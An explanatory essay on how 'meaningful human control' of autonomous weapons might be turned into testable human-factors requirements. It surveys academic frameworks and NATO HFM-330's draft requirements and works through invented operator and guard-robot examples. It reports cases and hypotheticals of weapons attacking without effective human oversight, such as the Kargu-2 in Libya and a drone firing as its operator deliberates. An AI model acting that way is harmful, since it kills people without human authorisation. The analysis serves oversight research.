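# Turning Meaningful Human Control of Weapons into Human-Factors Design Requirements

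## What is meaningful human control, and what does the loop leave out?

Meaningful human control is a standard that many states and campaigners want to set for weapons that find and attack targets by themselves. A weapon meets the standard if the people using it can make informed choices in time to bring about or prevent its effects, and can answer for those choices afterwards. The phrase began in 2013 as a political demand, which engineers cannot build from directly, so specialists in human factors (the study of how people perceive, decide and act with equipment, and the design of equipment to suit them) have tried to work out what screens, tasks and training operators would need for a real weapon to meet the standard.

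### Weapons that choose their targets

The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This definition covers a good deal of old equipment. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen points to the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, guns that defend ships against incoming threats and were developed in the 1970s without any AI. A sailor switches the gun on and sets limits on, for instance, a target's speed and angle of approach. The gun then searches for, tracks and fires at anything within those limits, including friendly aircraft. The Harpy works over a wider area. It is a loitering munition, an expendable uncrewed aircraft that flies a search pattern until its sensors find a target of a general class, such as an enemy radar, and then flies into it. With the Harpy, a person chooses only the kind of target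 and the rough area, whereas with an ordinary guided missile a person chooses the particular radar.

The American policy classes a weapon as autonomous if it can select targets without an operator, even if an operator can override it. NATO's definition of autonomy covers systems that function without outside intervention, and on a first reading it would exclude the ship's gun. A contributor to Just Security, writing while an update of the American policy was pending, complained that the term "has no settled meaning", which seems fair.

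### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised parliament that weapons "will always be under human control". A 2011 doctrine note from his own ministry was less firm. It described a drone that looks for a type of target and reports back to a supervisor, and said it was "only a small technical step" from there to a drone that fires based on its own sensors. The note said this would be lawful if the machine could be shown to assess the legal principles properly.

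Article 36, a British campaign group, saw how both statements could be true. Somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, so there is always human control if the term is read loosely enough. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 rejected that reading, called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and sketched some first conditions for it. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with putting human control at the centre of the argument.

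The phrase then spread to the UN talks in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for delegates by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, called it "one point of coalescence" there. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) was still urging states to preserve such control three days before the end of a week-long session. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), that session ended with an agreement to hold two more years of talks but no commitment to binding rules.

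The phrase "meaningful human control" succeeded partly because it left so much open. Article 36 (2016) acknowledged that "meaningful" marks a threshold states still have to define, and that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would have raised the same question. The American directive on autonomous weapons uses "appropriate" human judgment, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that it does not require a human in the loop, although officials often cite such a requirement. The phrase also became looser by accident. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed people dropping the words "over individual attacks", so one speaker might mean control over a weapon and another control over each use of it, which are different design tasks.

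### Why anyone wants it

The legal case starts from the fact that the law of armed conflict addresses people. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack": they must verify the target, choose the means, and call the attack off in certain circumstances. The group Article 36 infers from this that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgment. It worries that the word "attack" will be interpreted too broadly. If a commander could approve a month of hunting for targets across a province as a single attack, the legal check would remain formally in place but have very little effect.

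Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute, objects that no rule in the law of armed conflict explicitly requires human control, and that a weapon that passes its legal review is lawful. Article 36 had already conceded that there was no explicit rule, which is partly why it wanted a treaty. The legal argument for human control is stronger as a case for a new rule than as an interpretation of existing ones.

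The ethical case against autonomous weapons does not depend on how well they perform. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against such weapons even if they followed the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than soldiers do. The advocacy group Article 36 made a related point in 2013, that choosing to obey the law has value only in someone who is free to break it.

Military organisations tend to give safe and effective operation as their reason for human control, and that reason depends on performance. The Federation of American Scientists, reporting on the first version of the American directive in 2012, quoted its aim of reducing failures that lead to "unintended engagements". The directive's list of causes includes human error and human-machine interaction failures, alongside malfunctions, software errors and cyber attacks. A person at the controls is therefore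 both a safeguard and a possible source of failure. Trabucco adds that requiring a human to approve every shot gives up the speed for which a military buys such a weapon.

These reasons require different people to do different things. Someone there to catch the machine's mistakes needs evidence that the machine does not have. Someone there as a fail-safe needs a stop control that works, and someone there to be accountable needs at least to have understood the decision. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, attributes weak human control partly to states not having specified what the humans are supposed to accomplish.

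### The loop, and two operators inside it

People usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system finds a target, decides and acts. A person *in the loop* must approve each action before it happens. A person *on the loop* watches while the system acts and can intervene. A person *out of the loop* cannot intervene.

The operator's position in the loop can be a setting on the weapon, and sometimes a marketing claim. Before 2021 the Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 loitering munition as having both autonomous and manual modes. Then a UN panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it in March 2020 to attack militias without human supervision. STM replied that an operator performs its missions in full, on the "Man-in-the-Loop principle". Bode, who recounts the episode, thinks many loitering munitions have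 the same latent ability to attack without a human assessment.

Saying that an operator is in the loop, even when true, leaves out most of what one would want to know. Suppose two operators are both in the loop, so that neither one's weapon fires unless the operator presses a button. Operator A has one drone. She has four minutes to decide about a vehicle, and a camera on another aircraft gives her a view of it that is independent of the drone's software. Operator B has twenty drones. A box on his screen reads "enemy vehicle, 95%", he has eight seconds to decide, and he can see only the image the software used to produce that label. If each of his drones raises an alert every three minutes, a new alert arrives every nine seconds on average, leaving him about one second between decisions.

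Both operators press the button, and the log records a human authorisation in each case. But if the vehicle is really a school minibus, Operator A has a decent chance of seeing it. Operator B is free to refuse but has nothing to base a refusal on, and rejecting one alert in ten at random would not make him a better safeguard. He has only nominal human control, in which a person is formally in charge but lacks the time, the understanding or the means to change what happens. Article 36 made this point when it denied that someone pressing "fire" on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", has control in any substantive sense.

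Operator B is invented, but air-defence crews work under many of the same conditions. Bode traces the automation of air defence to the 1960s, when planners concluded that people could not react fast enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles. The crews became supervisors, who now have little to do for long stretches and then, often, a couple of seconds to decide whether to authorise force, with a system too complex for them to follow in detail. She found that such difficulties were among the factors in the shooting down of three airliners between 1988 and 2020 and in two friendly-fire cases from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. She relied on public sources, so her study is good evidence that the problem is real but can't reliably establish how much each difficulty contributed.

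A person on the loop can be even worse off, because a failure to respond may count as consent. Trabucco's Modern War Institute article opens with an imagined case in which a drone alerts its operators to a vehicle that will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, and the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco concludes that people ask too much about the operator and too little about the developers and the planner who allowed strikes in that setting.

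Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, extends this idea with a case that involves no autonomous weapon. A pilot flies to a military compound at night in heavy rain. Specialists have already chosen and vetted the target, the aircraft's systems identify it, the onboard computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the bomb steers itself by GPS. The pilot authorises the release without being able to see the target. Umbrello argues that control lies with the military organisation as a whole rather than in the cockpit. He is right that the pilot has little control. But careful planning helps only with what the planners foresaw, and if a bus has pulled into the compound since the briefing, nobody in the chain is in a position to notice.

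### Who takes the blame

The person at the end of the chain may have little power and still be blamed when something goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, found this pattern in a series of civilian accidents. She calls a human operator a "moral crumple zone" when he absorbs the blame for a failure over which he had limited control. This protects the reputation of the machine, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

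Her clearest case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the automation handed control to two relatively junior pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring such systems. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. Neither pilot could feel through his control stick what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed while the other pulled. When the aircraft's angle became extreme, the stall warning stopped because the computer treated the reading as invalid. It started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Despite these design problems, American headlines focused on the pilots.

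Elish does not claim that this happens every time. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to the manufacturer, partly because the public heard about the overdoses only after months of inquiry. She was also writing about press coverage and public perception, mainly in the United States, not court verdicts. Applying her idea to weapons is therefore an analogy, though an uncomfortably close one, since Operator B's approval is in the log.

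### What a designer would have to work with

The two operators differ in *workload*, the human-factors term for how much of a person's mental capacity a task takes up. Operator B's workload is too high, while that of the air-defence crew waiting for hours is too low. Low workload is also a hazard because attention drifts.

*Situation awareness* means noticing what matters around you, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. It depends heavily on the display. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, as Elish recounts, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a critical tank. The operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission afterwards asked for much more attention to human factors.

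*Calibrated trust* is reliance on a machine that matches how reliable it is in the case at hand, so more trust is not always better. An operator might rely on the machine in open desert, for example, but doubt it in a crowded street. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Wording may be enough to cause or prevent this bias. Trabucco suggests that operators might respond differently to a screen that reports a 95 per cent chance of an enemy than to one that stresses the 5 per cent chance of a mistake, although the two figures carry the same information.

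Engineers write *system requirements*, statements of what a system shall do, so that a test can show whether the system meets them. "The display shall show live video of the target within two seconds of an alert" is a system requirement, but "The operator shall be in control" is not, because no test could show that a system had failed to meet it. *Verification* is checking that a system meets its requirements, and the video requirement could be checked with a stopwatch. *Validation* is checking that the system does what its users need in real conditions. A buyer could end up with a system that passes verification but fails validation, for example if the video always arrives in a second and a half but an operator with twenty drones never looks at it.

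Elish notes that an aircraft autopilot works correctly by the standards of its certification as long as the pilot gets a specified amount of time to take over. Whether pilots can really take over in that time depends on both the pilot and the machine, and she found no certification that covers it. Flight 447 crashed after a handover that exposed this gap. For weapons, the open question is whether anyone can write down the conditions that separate Operator A from Operator B, test whether a weapon system provides them, and certify the result.

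## What conditions must hold for a person to be in control?

States at the Geneva talks agreed in 2018 that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but they have agreed on little else. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) favour requiring meaningful human control but called it "little more than an empty box". Several groups have tried to define it, usually by splitting control into conditions.

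### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted an older theory of free will and moral responsibility into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. *Tracing* means that what the system does, and could do, leads back to at least one person among its designers or users who properly understands it, technically and morally.

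Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, explain tracking with a thermometer. The mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity, so the thermometer tracks only temperature. Similarly, a Harpy tracks radar emissions. If the enemy parks the radar beside a hospital, the commander's reasons for attacking it change but the Harpy's flight does not. The attack can therefore fail the tracking condition even when the munition works perfectly, unless somebody has made sure there are no hospitals in the search area. That person's check counts because the condition applies to the people and the machine together.

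Tracing fails if, for instance, the person supervising an automated car does not know the traffic rules. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes tracing a little differently, as the presence of people who can exert control and bear moral responsibility. The difference matters for weapons because an engineer may understand a munition completely but have no power over it once it has left the factory.

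Cavalcante Siebert's team of thirteen, which included van den Hoven, wanted something designers could act on. They started from the two conditions, brainstormed ways to satisfy them and grouped the results into four properties:

- The system has an explicit moral operating domain and stays inside it. Carmakers already define the roads, weather and traffic in which their automation should work, and the team would add values and social norms to that description.
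- The people and the machine have compatible representations of the system and its surroundings.
- A person's responsibility is in proportion to that person's ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect what the machine does to the actions of people who know they are morally responsible.

The properties come from expert reasoning, not from experiments, but they are useful for finding faults. One of the team's two running examples is a car that its maker advertises as able to complete a whole trip by itself. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but must stay alert throughout and take over when an alarm sounds, and the car does not check whether the driver is alert. The driver has the authority to take over but, after an hour of doing nothing, may not have the ability. Holding the driver fully responsible would breach the third property, which is more or less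 a design rule against Elish's moral crumple zone.

### Conditions drawn from law and practice

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from the weapons that armed forces already use. Their test case is a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft too far away to see. The pilot may have only seconds, knows the target only through sensors and processors, and relies on a computer to guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control, so they reject any definition that excludes it.

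They identify three elements: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the attack is lawful; and sound design, testing and training give operators effective control. The third is there mainly because of a worry that one malfunction in an autonomous weapon could lead it to attack many wrong targets. The elements set no measurable threshold for terms such as "informed" and "properly trained", so a supplier could apply both to Operator B, who has eight seconds and a "95%" label, and a tester would have no figure to dispute the claim.

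Lawyers have been more willing to let the answer vary with the weapon. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini give the person three jobs: prevent unlawful attacks when the machine errs, make it possible to hold somebody accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decision. They think no single formula secures all three for every weapon, so they propose "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon works. The "then" part sets one of five levels of human control, from a person who picks the target and starts the attack down to a machine left alone after launch.

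By default, a person must choose the target, with or without suggestions from a program. States could agree on exceptions. For example, a supervisor with a veto may be enough for a weapon that defends an occupied ship or base, which would keep the Phalanx legal. If planners have already mapped a known military target, an operator may approve the machine's selection. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making make a weapon harder to predict, so they count in favour of stricter control. A weapon that needs nobody after launch never qualifies for an exception.

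An inspector can check who selects the target, which is an advantage over requiring an "informed" operator. But if a program proposed the vehicle to both Operator A and Operator B, they would be at the same level, and the rules would treat them alike. The differences between them concern training and design, which Amoroso and Tamburrini cover in other parts of their proposed treaty. States would have to teach users the limits of autonomous targeting, and designers would have to give operators understandable information about how the machine processes data and why it recommends an action. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider who selects and approves the target more crucial than the quality of the operator's involvement, but for these two operators the quality of involvement matters more.

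Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, sorted the common ground among earlier proposals into five facets: awareness, weaponeering (matching the weapon and its settings to the target), control of the context in which the weapon acts, predictability, and accountability. The order is useful because later facets depend on earlier ones. Awareness of the weapon and of the situation on the ground informs the choice of weapon and the limits on its use. Awareness and those limits together allow a commander to predict what will happen. Accountability comes last because a commander who could not foresee what a weapon would do may lack the knowledge or intent that a war-crimes conviction requires. Kwik lists three ways awareness can fail: ignorance of the system, automation bias, and too little knowledge of the surroundings. Since a failure of awareness undermines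 every later facet, it would make sense for testers to begin there.

Calvert objects that nearly all of this scheme depends on the operator. After comparing work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, Calvert distinguishes *proximal* control, by those close to the operation, from *distal* control, by designers, regulators and society, who act over longer periods and can keep adjusting a system after its release. Operator B has proximal control, but whoever decided to give him twenty drones had distal control and probably did more to determine what happens to the minibus. Calvert's framework arranges the parts of a system by their closeness to the technology. It is deliberately generic, so each field has to supply its own details.

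The table below compares the main conditions in each proposal. A tick marks something a tester could observe, leaving aside who would set the pass mark, and a dash means the conditions contain nothing specific.

| Proposal | Time to decide | Information | Workload | Training | Interface | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and tracing | – | Someone understands the system technically ✓ and morally | – | – | – | Leads back to that person |
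| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | – | Representations compatible with the machine's ✓ | – | – | Links between machine and human actions ✓ | In proportion to ability and authority |
| Horowitz and Scharre | No minimum; seconds can be enough | Enough to ensure a lawful attack | – | Proper training ✓ | Design and testing for effective control ✓ | Operator decides consciously |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | – | How the machine processes data, and its reasons ✓ | – | Limits of autonomous targeting ✓ | Choice, approval or veto, as the rule requires ✓ | A moral agent decides |
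| Kwik | – | The weapon and the target area ✓ | – | Poor training undermines awareness ✓ | – | Depends on awareness and prediction |
| Calvert | Left to each field | Left to each field | Left to each field | Experience and training improve control ✓ | Left to each field | Shared by people near and far |

Every row has an entry in the responsibility column, but none is ticked. The workload column contains no requirements. Workload could fall under "ability" or "effective control", but none of the proposals names it as a condition, although it accounts for much of the gap between the two operators. Even the ticked entries are only a start, because a tester can confirm that a screen gives a reason for each recommendation without learning whether someone with eight seconds to read that reason can use it.

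### Who does what

Two engineers had already complained about vocabulary. Canellas and Haga (2016), in *Lost in Translation*, an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, blame three years of stalled UN meetings on the lack of a shared technical language. They compare the wording of two groups that both want a ban. Article 36 asked that the operator have "adequate contextual information", and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control asked for "full contextual and situational awareness". Article 36 wanted "a positive action by a human operator", where the committee wanted "active cognitive participation in the attack". From the words alone, nobody can tell where the two groups disagree. If either text became law, each government and manufacturer would decide for itself what "adequate" means, and a cynical one could keep to the letter while ignoring the purpose. (Canellas and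 Haga also note that such rules would outlaw weapons that nobody disputes.)

Their remedy comes from cognitive systems engineering, the study of how people and machines work together in complicated and dangerous jobs. Its central tool here is *function allocation*, the division of work between person and machine, which can be as simple as a list of every function and the person or machine that performs it. Canellas and Haga drew up such lists for the three classes of weapon in the American directive and for two definitions of meaningful human control. They found that either definition would make all three classes illegal for a single reason, which had not been stated so plainly in three years of talks. The definitions assign the function of engaging targets to the person, while the directive assigns it to the weapon.

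Feigh and Pritchett's *Requirements for effective function allocation* reviews the research, much of it on aviation, and derives five requirements for a good allocation.

1. Each person or machine can perform every function it receives. Designers often break this rule by automating whatever they can and leaving the rest to the human, who typically ends up monitoring the machine. People do that badly. Paul Fitts, who in 1951 published a well-known list of what men and machines each do better, suggested that machines should monitor men.
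2. Each can perform all of its functions together, in realistic conditions. An average can mislead here, since automation often lowers the workload on a quiet day and raises it sharply in an emergency.
3. The team can manage the extra work that dividing the job creates, such as communicating, waiting and interrupting.
4. The division fits the way the work unfolds. If a pilot controls the aircraft's pitch while an automatic throttle controls its speed, each change of speed also alters the pitch, and the pilot has to correct for a decision the machine made.
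5. Designers choose the division deliberately and early, before the technology and the screens have settled it for them.

On paper, the two operators can have the same allocation of tasks. The machine finds and labels the vehicle, and the operator checks the label, looks for civilians and authorises the attack. Operator B fails the first requirement because he cannot verify a label using only the image that produced it. He also fails the second because his alerts leave him almost no time to report to a commander or ask the system to hold fire.

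Canellas and Haga list eight measures that engineers can use to assess how work is divided between people and machines, including workload, untimely interruptions and mismatches between authority (who performs a function) and responsibility (who answers for the result). In studies of airline cockpits, Pritchett and others modelled several ways of dividing the work between crew and autopilot, counted the mismatches in each, and ran simulations to see which division put the least load on the crew. If we count mismatches from the allocation on paper, each of the two operators has two, for finding and for labelling. Operator B's count rises to four only if the analyst recognises that Operator B cannot really check labels or look for civilians, so the count depends on how accurately the analyst describes what each operator can do. Feigh and Pritchett warn that many faults in an allocation appear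 only in detailed simulation or real operations, and in 2016 Canellas and Haga knew of no such simulation for weapons.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof had objected to a similar attempt at precision, which split autonomy into several dimensions. She thought such gradations useful for research but "unnecessarily precise for a legal document". Canellas and Haga answer that drafters who do not understand a system will leave loopholes for the people who build it. A treaty could state the duty and leave the figures to a technical standard, as law does for aircraft. Cummings (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, examined two real military engagements and reached much the same conclusion, that the debate over control is "really a discussion about role allocation".

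### Can measurement settle a moral condition?

A defender of tracking and tracing can reply that function allocation answers a different question. It shows whether people and machines can do the work together, while tracking and tracing concern whether the right reasons govern a killing and whether anyone can answer for it, which no set of measurements can establish. Canellas and Haga partly agree. They recommend their technical language because it is neutral and would be useful whether autonomous weapons are banned or permitted.

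The reply is less convincing for tracking. Tracking is a claim about what would happen if the reasons were different, and a trial can vary the reasons. Testers could stage the same approach by a tank, a school minibus and a tank whose crew is surrendering. If the operator and the weapon together respond the same way each time, they do not track the reasons that matter, and testers can establish this without a theory of free will. Passing the trial would prove much less, because a war will produce situations that the testers did not think of. Whoever chooses the test situations also has to decide which reasons count. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues raise this problem when they ask how to define the relevant human in a given situation.

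Calvert describes a method from automated driving that scores tracing. Analysts break the system into driver, vehicle and traffic environment, then work out step by step how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. The score could help a buyer choose between two designs. But it measures the power to control more than the moral understanding that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted, and it cannot by itself establish how much is enough for a weapon.

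Data alone cannot settle some disagreements about human control. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that nobody has to supervise a weapon while it acts, provided that people set its parameters, limit its deployment and tie each use to a distinct human decision. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, would prohibit weapons that leave people out of the loop but accept some supervised ones under strict conditions. Even if both read the same flawless trial results for a munition that nobody can recall after launch, they could still disagree about whether anyone controls it, because the trials would not show whether control requires supervision while the weapon acts.

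The reply is right that a good score cannot prove control, but a bad score can disprove it, which is more useful to a designer.

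## What requirements has NATO's human factors panel written?

Researchers under NATO's Human Factors and Medicine Panel, one of seven technical panels in the alliance's Science and Technology Organization, have spent several years deciding what a score for human control should measure. The panel produces research, so its publications do not oblige member states to buy or refuse a weapon. Its work on human control covers military AI in general, and weapons are the hardest case.

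### Six dimensions of control

The panel began with an exploratory team, HFM-ET-178, whose members came from NASA and from research institutes in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden. *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control* (Van Diggelen, 2019) describes the kind of problem that worried them. A warship's crew notices small craft moving towards the ship. Some are probably fishing boats, one is fast and probably an attack craft, and something low and slow is probably a drone. The crew has little time and too much information, and the enemy may be trying to mislead them.

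The team divided human control into six dimensions, which Boardman and Butcher first set out. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, later built on them. Both work at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, though they do not speak for ministry policy. The dimensions are:

1. Freedom of choice: how far the person can choose among all the possible courses of action.
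2. Ability to affect the system: whether the person has the means to change what it does, either as it acts or beforehand by setting limits.
3. Time: whether the person has long enough to take in the information, decide and intervene.
4. Understanding of the situation: whether the person's picture of events is accurate enough for an informed choice.
5. Understanding of the system: whether the person knows enough about its state to judge where its information came from, how good it is and why it recommends what it does.
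6. Ability to predict: whether the person can foresee how the system will behave in different circumstances.

Each dimension is a matter of degree, so a weapon gets a profile of scores rather than a yes or no. Operator B would get some credit for freedom of choice because he can refuse an attack, but close to nothing on most of the other dimensions.

The six dimensions include time, which the earlier proposals barely covered. Like those proposals, they omit workload. They also omit responsibility, which every earlier proposal included in some form, so a crew could do well on all six dimensions without its ministry knowing who should answer for a wrongful attack. Boardman and McNeish do want clear lines of accountability, but they list them among operating procedures, which a designer does not control.

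### HFM-330 and its distinctions

In 2021 the panel held a workshop in Berlin, HFM-322, with van Diggelen as co-chair. A research group, HFM-330, spent four years on the subject. One of the first things it needed was a common description, because people describe control of autonomous weapons in many ways. Boardman and McNeish tabulate the words that people combine: four verbs such as "maintaining", five adjectives such as "meaningful" and nine nouns such as "judgment", which make 180 possible phrases.

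HFM-330's working description of meaningful human control is that people can make informed choices in time to influence an AI-based system, to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one, now or later. Van Diggelen's 2019 slides already contained the beginning of this description. Boardman and Butcher had earlier described control as the ability to make timely, informed choices that enable "the best possible operational outcomes". The newer wording is better for a weapon because it makes preventing harm part of control and includes later harm, such as a munition hitting a bus an hour after launch. Like the six dimensions, it does not address whether anyone can be held accountable for the effect.

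NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), the group's final report, classifies control by when people exercise it, who exercises it and what they act on. With the Phalanx gun, a sailor has *prior* control when limiting the speed and angle of the targets it may engage, and *real-time* control when stopping it as it tracks an aircraft. Control is *single* if only that sailor has it and *distributed* if the captain, the planners and the software's developers share it. It is *direct* when someone operates the gun and *indirect* when, for example, a captain keeps the ship away from an airline route, which changes what the gun can hit.

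Boardman and McNeish explain that real-time control is sometimes impossible because an enemy can jam the radio link, a missile can arrive too fast, a system can process more information than anyone can follow, or there can be more machines than people can watch. People then have to exercise control beforehand, and for that control to be meaningful, they have to allow for the moral, ethical and legal situations that might arise. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, likewise treat control as something several people exercise over a long period. They applied some of their methods, including reusable patterns for dividing work within a team, to an imagined search-and-rescue mission with soldiers and robots.

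These distinctions also make control easier to claim, because every weapon is under some prior, distributed and indirect control. Article 36 rejected this loose reading. The condition about foreseeing moral and legal situations keeps the broader notion from covering every weapon, but it is also the hardest part to test.

The final report, published in December 2025, offers 17 candidate methods for securing human control. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, they range from design guidelines to metrics for situation awareness and training for whole organisations. The group says no universal solution exists and hopes the methods will be a basis for further research. Buyers therefore cannot yet treat them as a standard for suppliers to meet.

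The group uses a "holistic bowtie model" to show how the methods fit together. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), including Cavalcante Siebert and several members of HFM-330, had developed it in a book chapter, *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*. The model links one person working with one machine to the larger systems around them, first organisations and then societies. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026) lists Earth and space among the model's outermost levels, which is further than most weapons testers will need to go. The nearer levels can help a project find the people whose decisions limit an operator's control, such as whoever gave Operator B his twenty drones, but the model does not show how many drones to take away.

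### The draft requirements

HFM-330 also drafted nine example system requirements from the six dimensions, and Boardman and McNeish reproduce them. Each one follows the words "systems containing AI functions SHALL". In seven of them, the decisive quantity is a blank in square brackets for each project to fill in.

The **freedom of choice** requirement is that the system must provide "[sufficient freedom of choice]" for a trained person to affect its behaviour. This is the weakest draft because the bracketed phrase only repeats the name of the dimension and has no obvious unit. If a project counted the options on the screen, a menu with ten ways to attack and no way to wait would score higher than a choice between firing and waiting. Freedom of choice also depends partly on things the supplier cannot control. For example, an operator whose commander punishes every refusal has less freedom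 than appears on the screen.

**Ability to affect the system.** One draft calls for "[sufficient functionality]", which a project can at least turn into a list of controls, such as pause, return and change the search area. The other draft has no bracketed term and requires the system to let a trained person constrain its effects, for example by time, area or permitted actions. A tester can check this by drawing a boundary on the map and sending the machine towards it. But one kind of limit is enough, and the draft sets no minimum for how tight or reliable it must be. The Harpy would probably pass, since its user chooses the search area.

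**Time.** The system must provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation and the system's state, predict the system's behaviour, decide what to do, and act. How much time is sufficient depends on the other bracketed terms, because a more accurate picture takes longer to form. The wording also requires the system to provide something the enemy partly controls. If a missile arrives in ten seconds, no supplier can provide thirty. The draft is still useful in such cases, because failing it shows that people must exercise control earlier or that the machine should not do the task.

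**Understanding of the situation.** Two of the nine draft requirements call for the information a trained person needs to form a "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding. One covers the current situation, and the other covers the likely situation while the system acts without supervision. The second may be the most demanding of the nine because it requires a forecast. For a munition that searches for two hours, someone has to decide how accurately the operator must predict, at launch, where the buses will be. For both drafts, a tester would have to check what the operator understands as well as what the display contains.

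**Understanding of the system.** The draft requirement uses the same bracketed phrase, "[sufficiently accurate]", but covers only the system's state. The dimension also includes the origin and quality of the machine's information and the reasons for its recommendations. A supplier could display the drone's battery, position and mode, argue that the requirement is met, and leave Operator B with an unexplained "95%".

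**Ability to predict.** A trained person must be able to predict the system's behaviour, in its surroundings, with "[sufficient accuracy]". This looks like the easiest of the seven blanks to measure. A tester can pause a simulation, ask the operator what the machine will do next, and then let it run to check the answer. The project still has to decide which questions to ask and how many right answers are enough. The ninth draft, which has no bracket, calls for suitable training environments where people can learn what the system does and where it fails.

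Some undefined terms in the drafts are not marked with brackets. "Suitable" is one, and "appropriately trained" is a bigger one because it appears in eight of the nine drafts. If operators fail an acceptance trial, the supplier can blame their training and the buyer can blame the machine. Cummings would have authorities certify people and machines as a team, which would leave less room for that argument.

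Boardman and McNeish acknowledge that the drafts are unfinished. Their footnote defines a requirement as unambiguous, testable or measurable, and necessary, and by that standard the seven drafts with brackets are templates. Each project has to do its own analysis, supply the measurable criteria and write the acceptance tests, which will probably involve real users in live or simulated conditions. They defend this on the grounds that purpose, threat, time pressure and legal rules differ between military AI applications, so a single figure would be wrong for nearly all of them.

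That is a good reason not to print one number, but it leaves the choice to the project, which has a schedule to keep and an interest in a number the weapon can already meet. Canellas and Haga had the same worry about "adequate" information in a treaty. The brackets are still better than "adequate", because a project that uses the template has to write down its figure, which a lawyer or an independent tester can then dispute.

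### Filling in one bracket

One of HFM-330's own scenarios involves an armed ground robot in a tunnel. A simpler, invented robot is enough to show what filling in a bracket takes. It guards a fuel depot at night. Its thermal camera picks up people and vehicles 150 metres away, and its software labels them. It may fire on anything it has labelled hostile that comes within 50 metres, unless the operator, who watches over a radio link, cancels. A requirement based on the time dimension might read:

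> When the robot labels a person or vehicle as hostile, it SHALL show the operator the label and live video at least [X] seconds before it can fire, and SHALL NOT fire if the operator cancels.

An intruder has to cross 100 metres between detection and the firing line. If the software and the radio link together take five seconds, the operator has five seconds less than the intruder's crossing time.

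| Approach | Speed | Time to cross 100 m | Time left for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 1.4 m/s | 71 s | 66 s |
| Running | 5 m/s | 20 s | 15 s |
| By vehicle | 20 m/s | 5 s | 0 s |

To replace X with a number, the project would have to know:

1. What the operator must rule out. A returning patrol, a worker carrying a long tool and an intruder trying to surrender each take a different kind of look.
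2. How long trained operators need for that, including the slow ones. Suppose trials show that half of them decide within 9 seconds but one in twenty needs more than 22.
3. What else the operator is doing. A figure from a rested operator with one robot may not hold at four in the morning with three.
4. How intruders are likely to approach, and how far fog, walls or parked trucks cut down the 150 metres.
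5. How long the software and the link take on a bad day, and what the robot does if the link fails during the countdown.
6. How many wrongful shootings the state will risk in order to stop how many attacks.

A project can measure or estimate the first five, though not cheaply. The sixth is a decision about whose lives to put at risk, which an engineer has no authority to make.

The invented trial results show why somebody must. Setting X at 22 seconds gives nineteen out of twenty operators enough time to decide. But a runner reaches the firing line in 15 seconds, so he would be 15 metres from the robot before it could fire. Setting X at 15 seconds stops the runner at the line, but the slower operators would still be deciding when the robot fired. For the vehicle, no useful value of X works.

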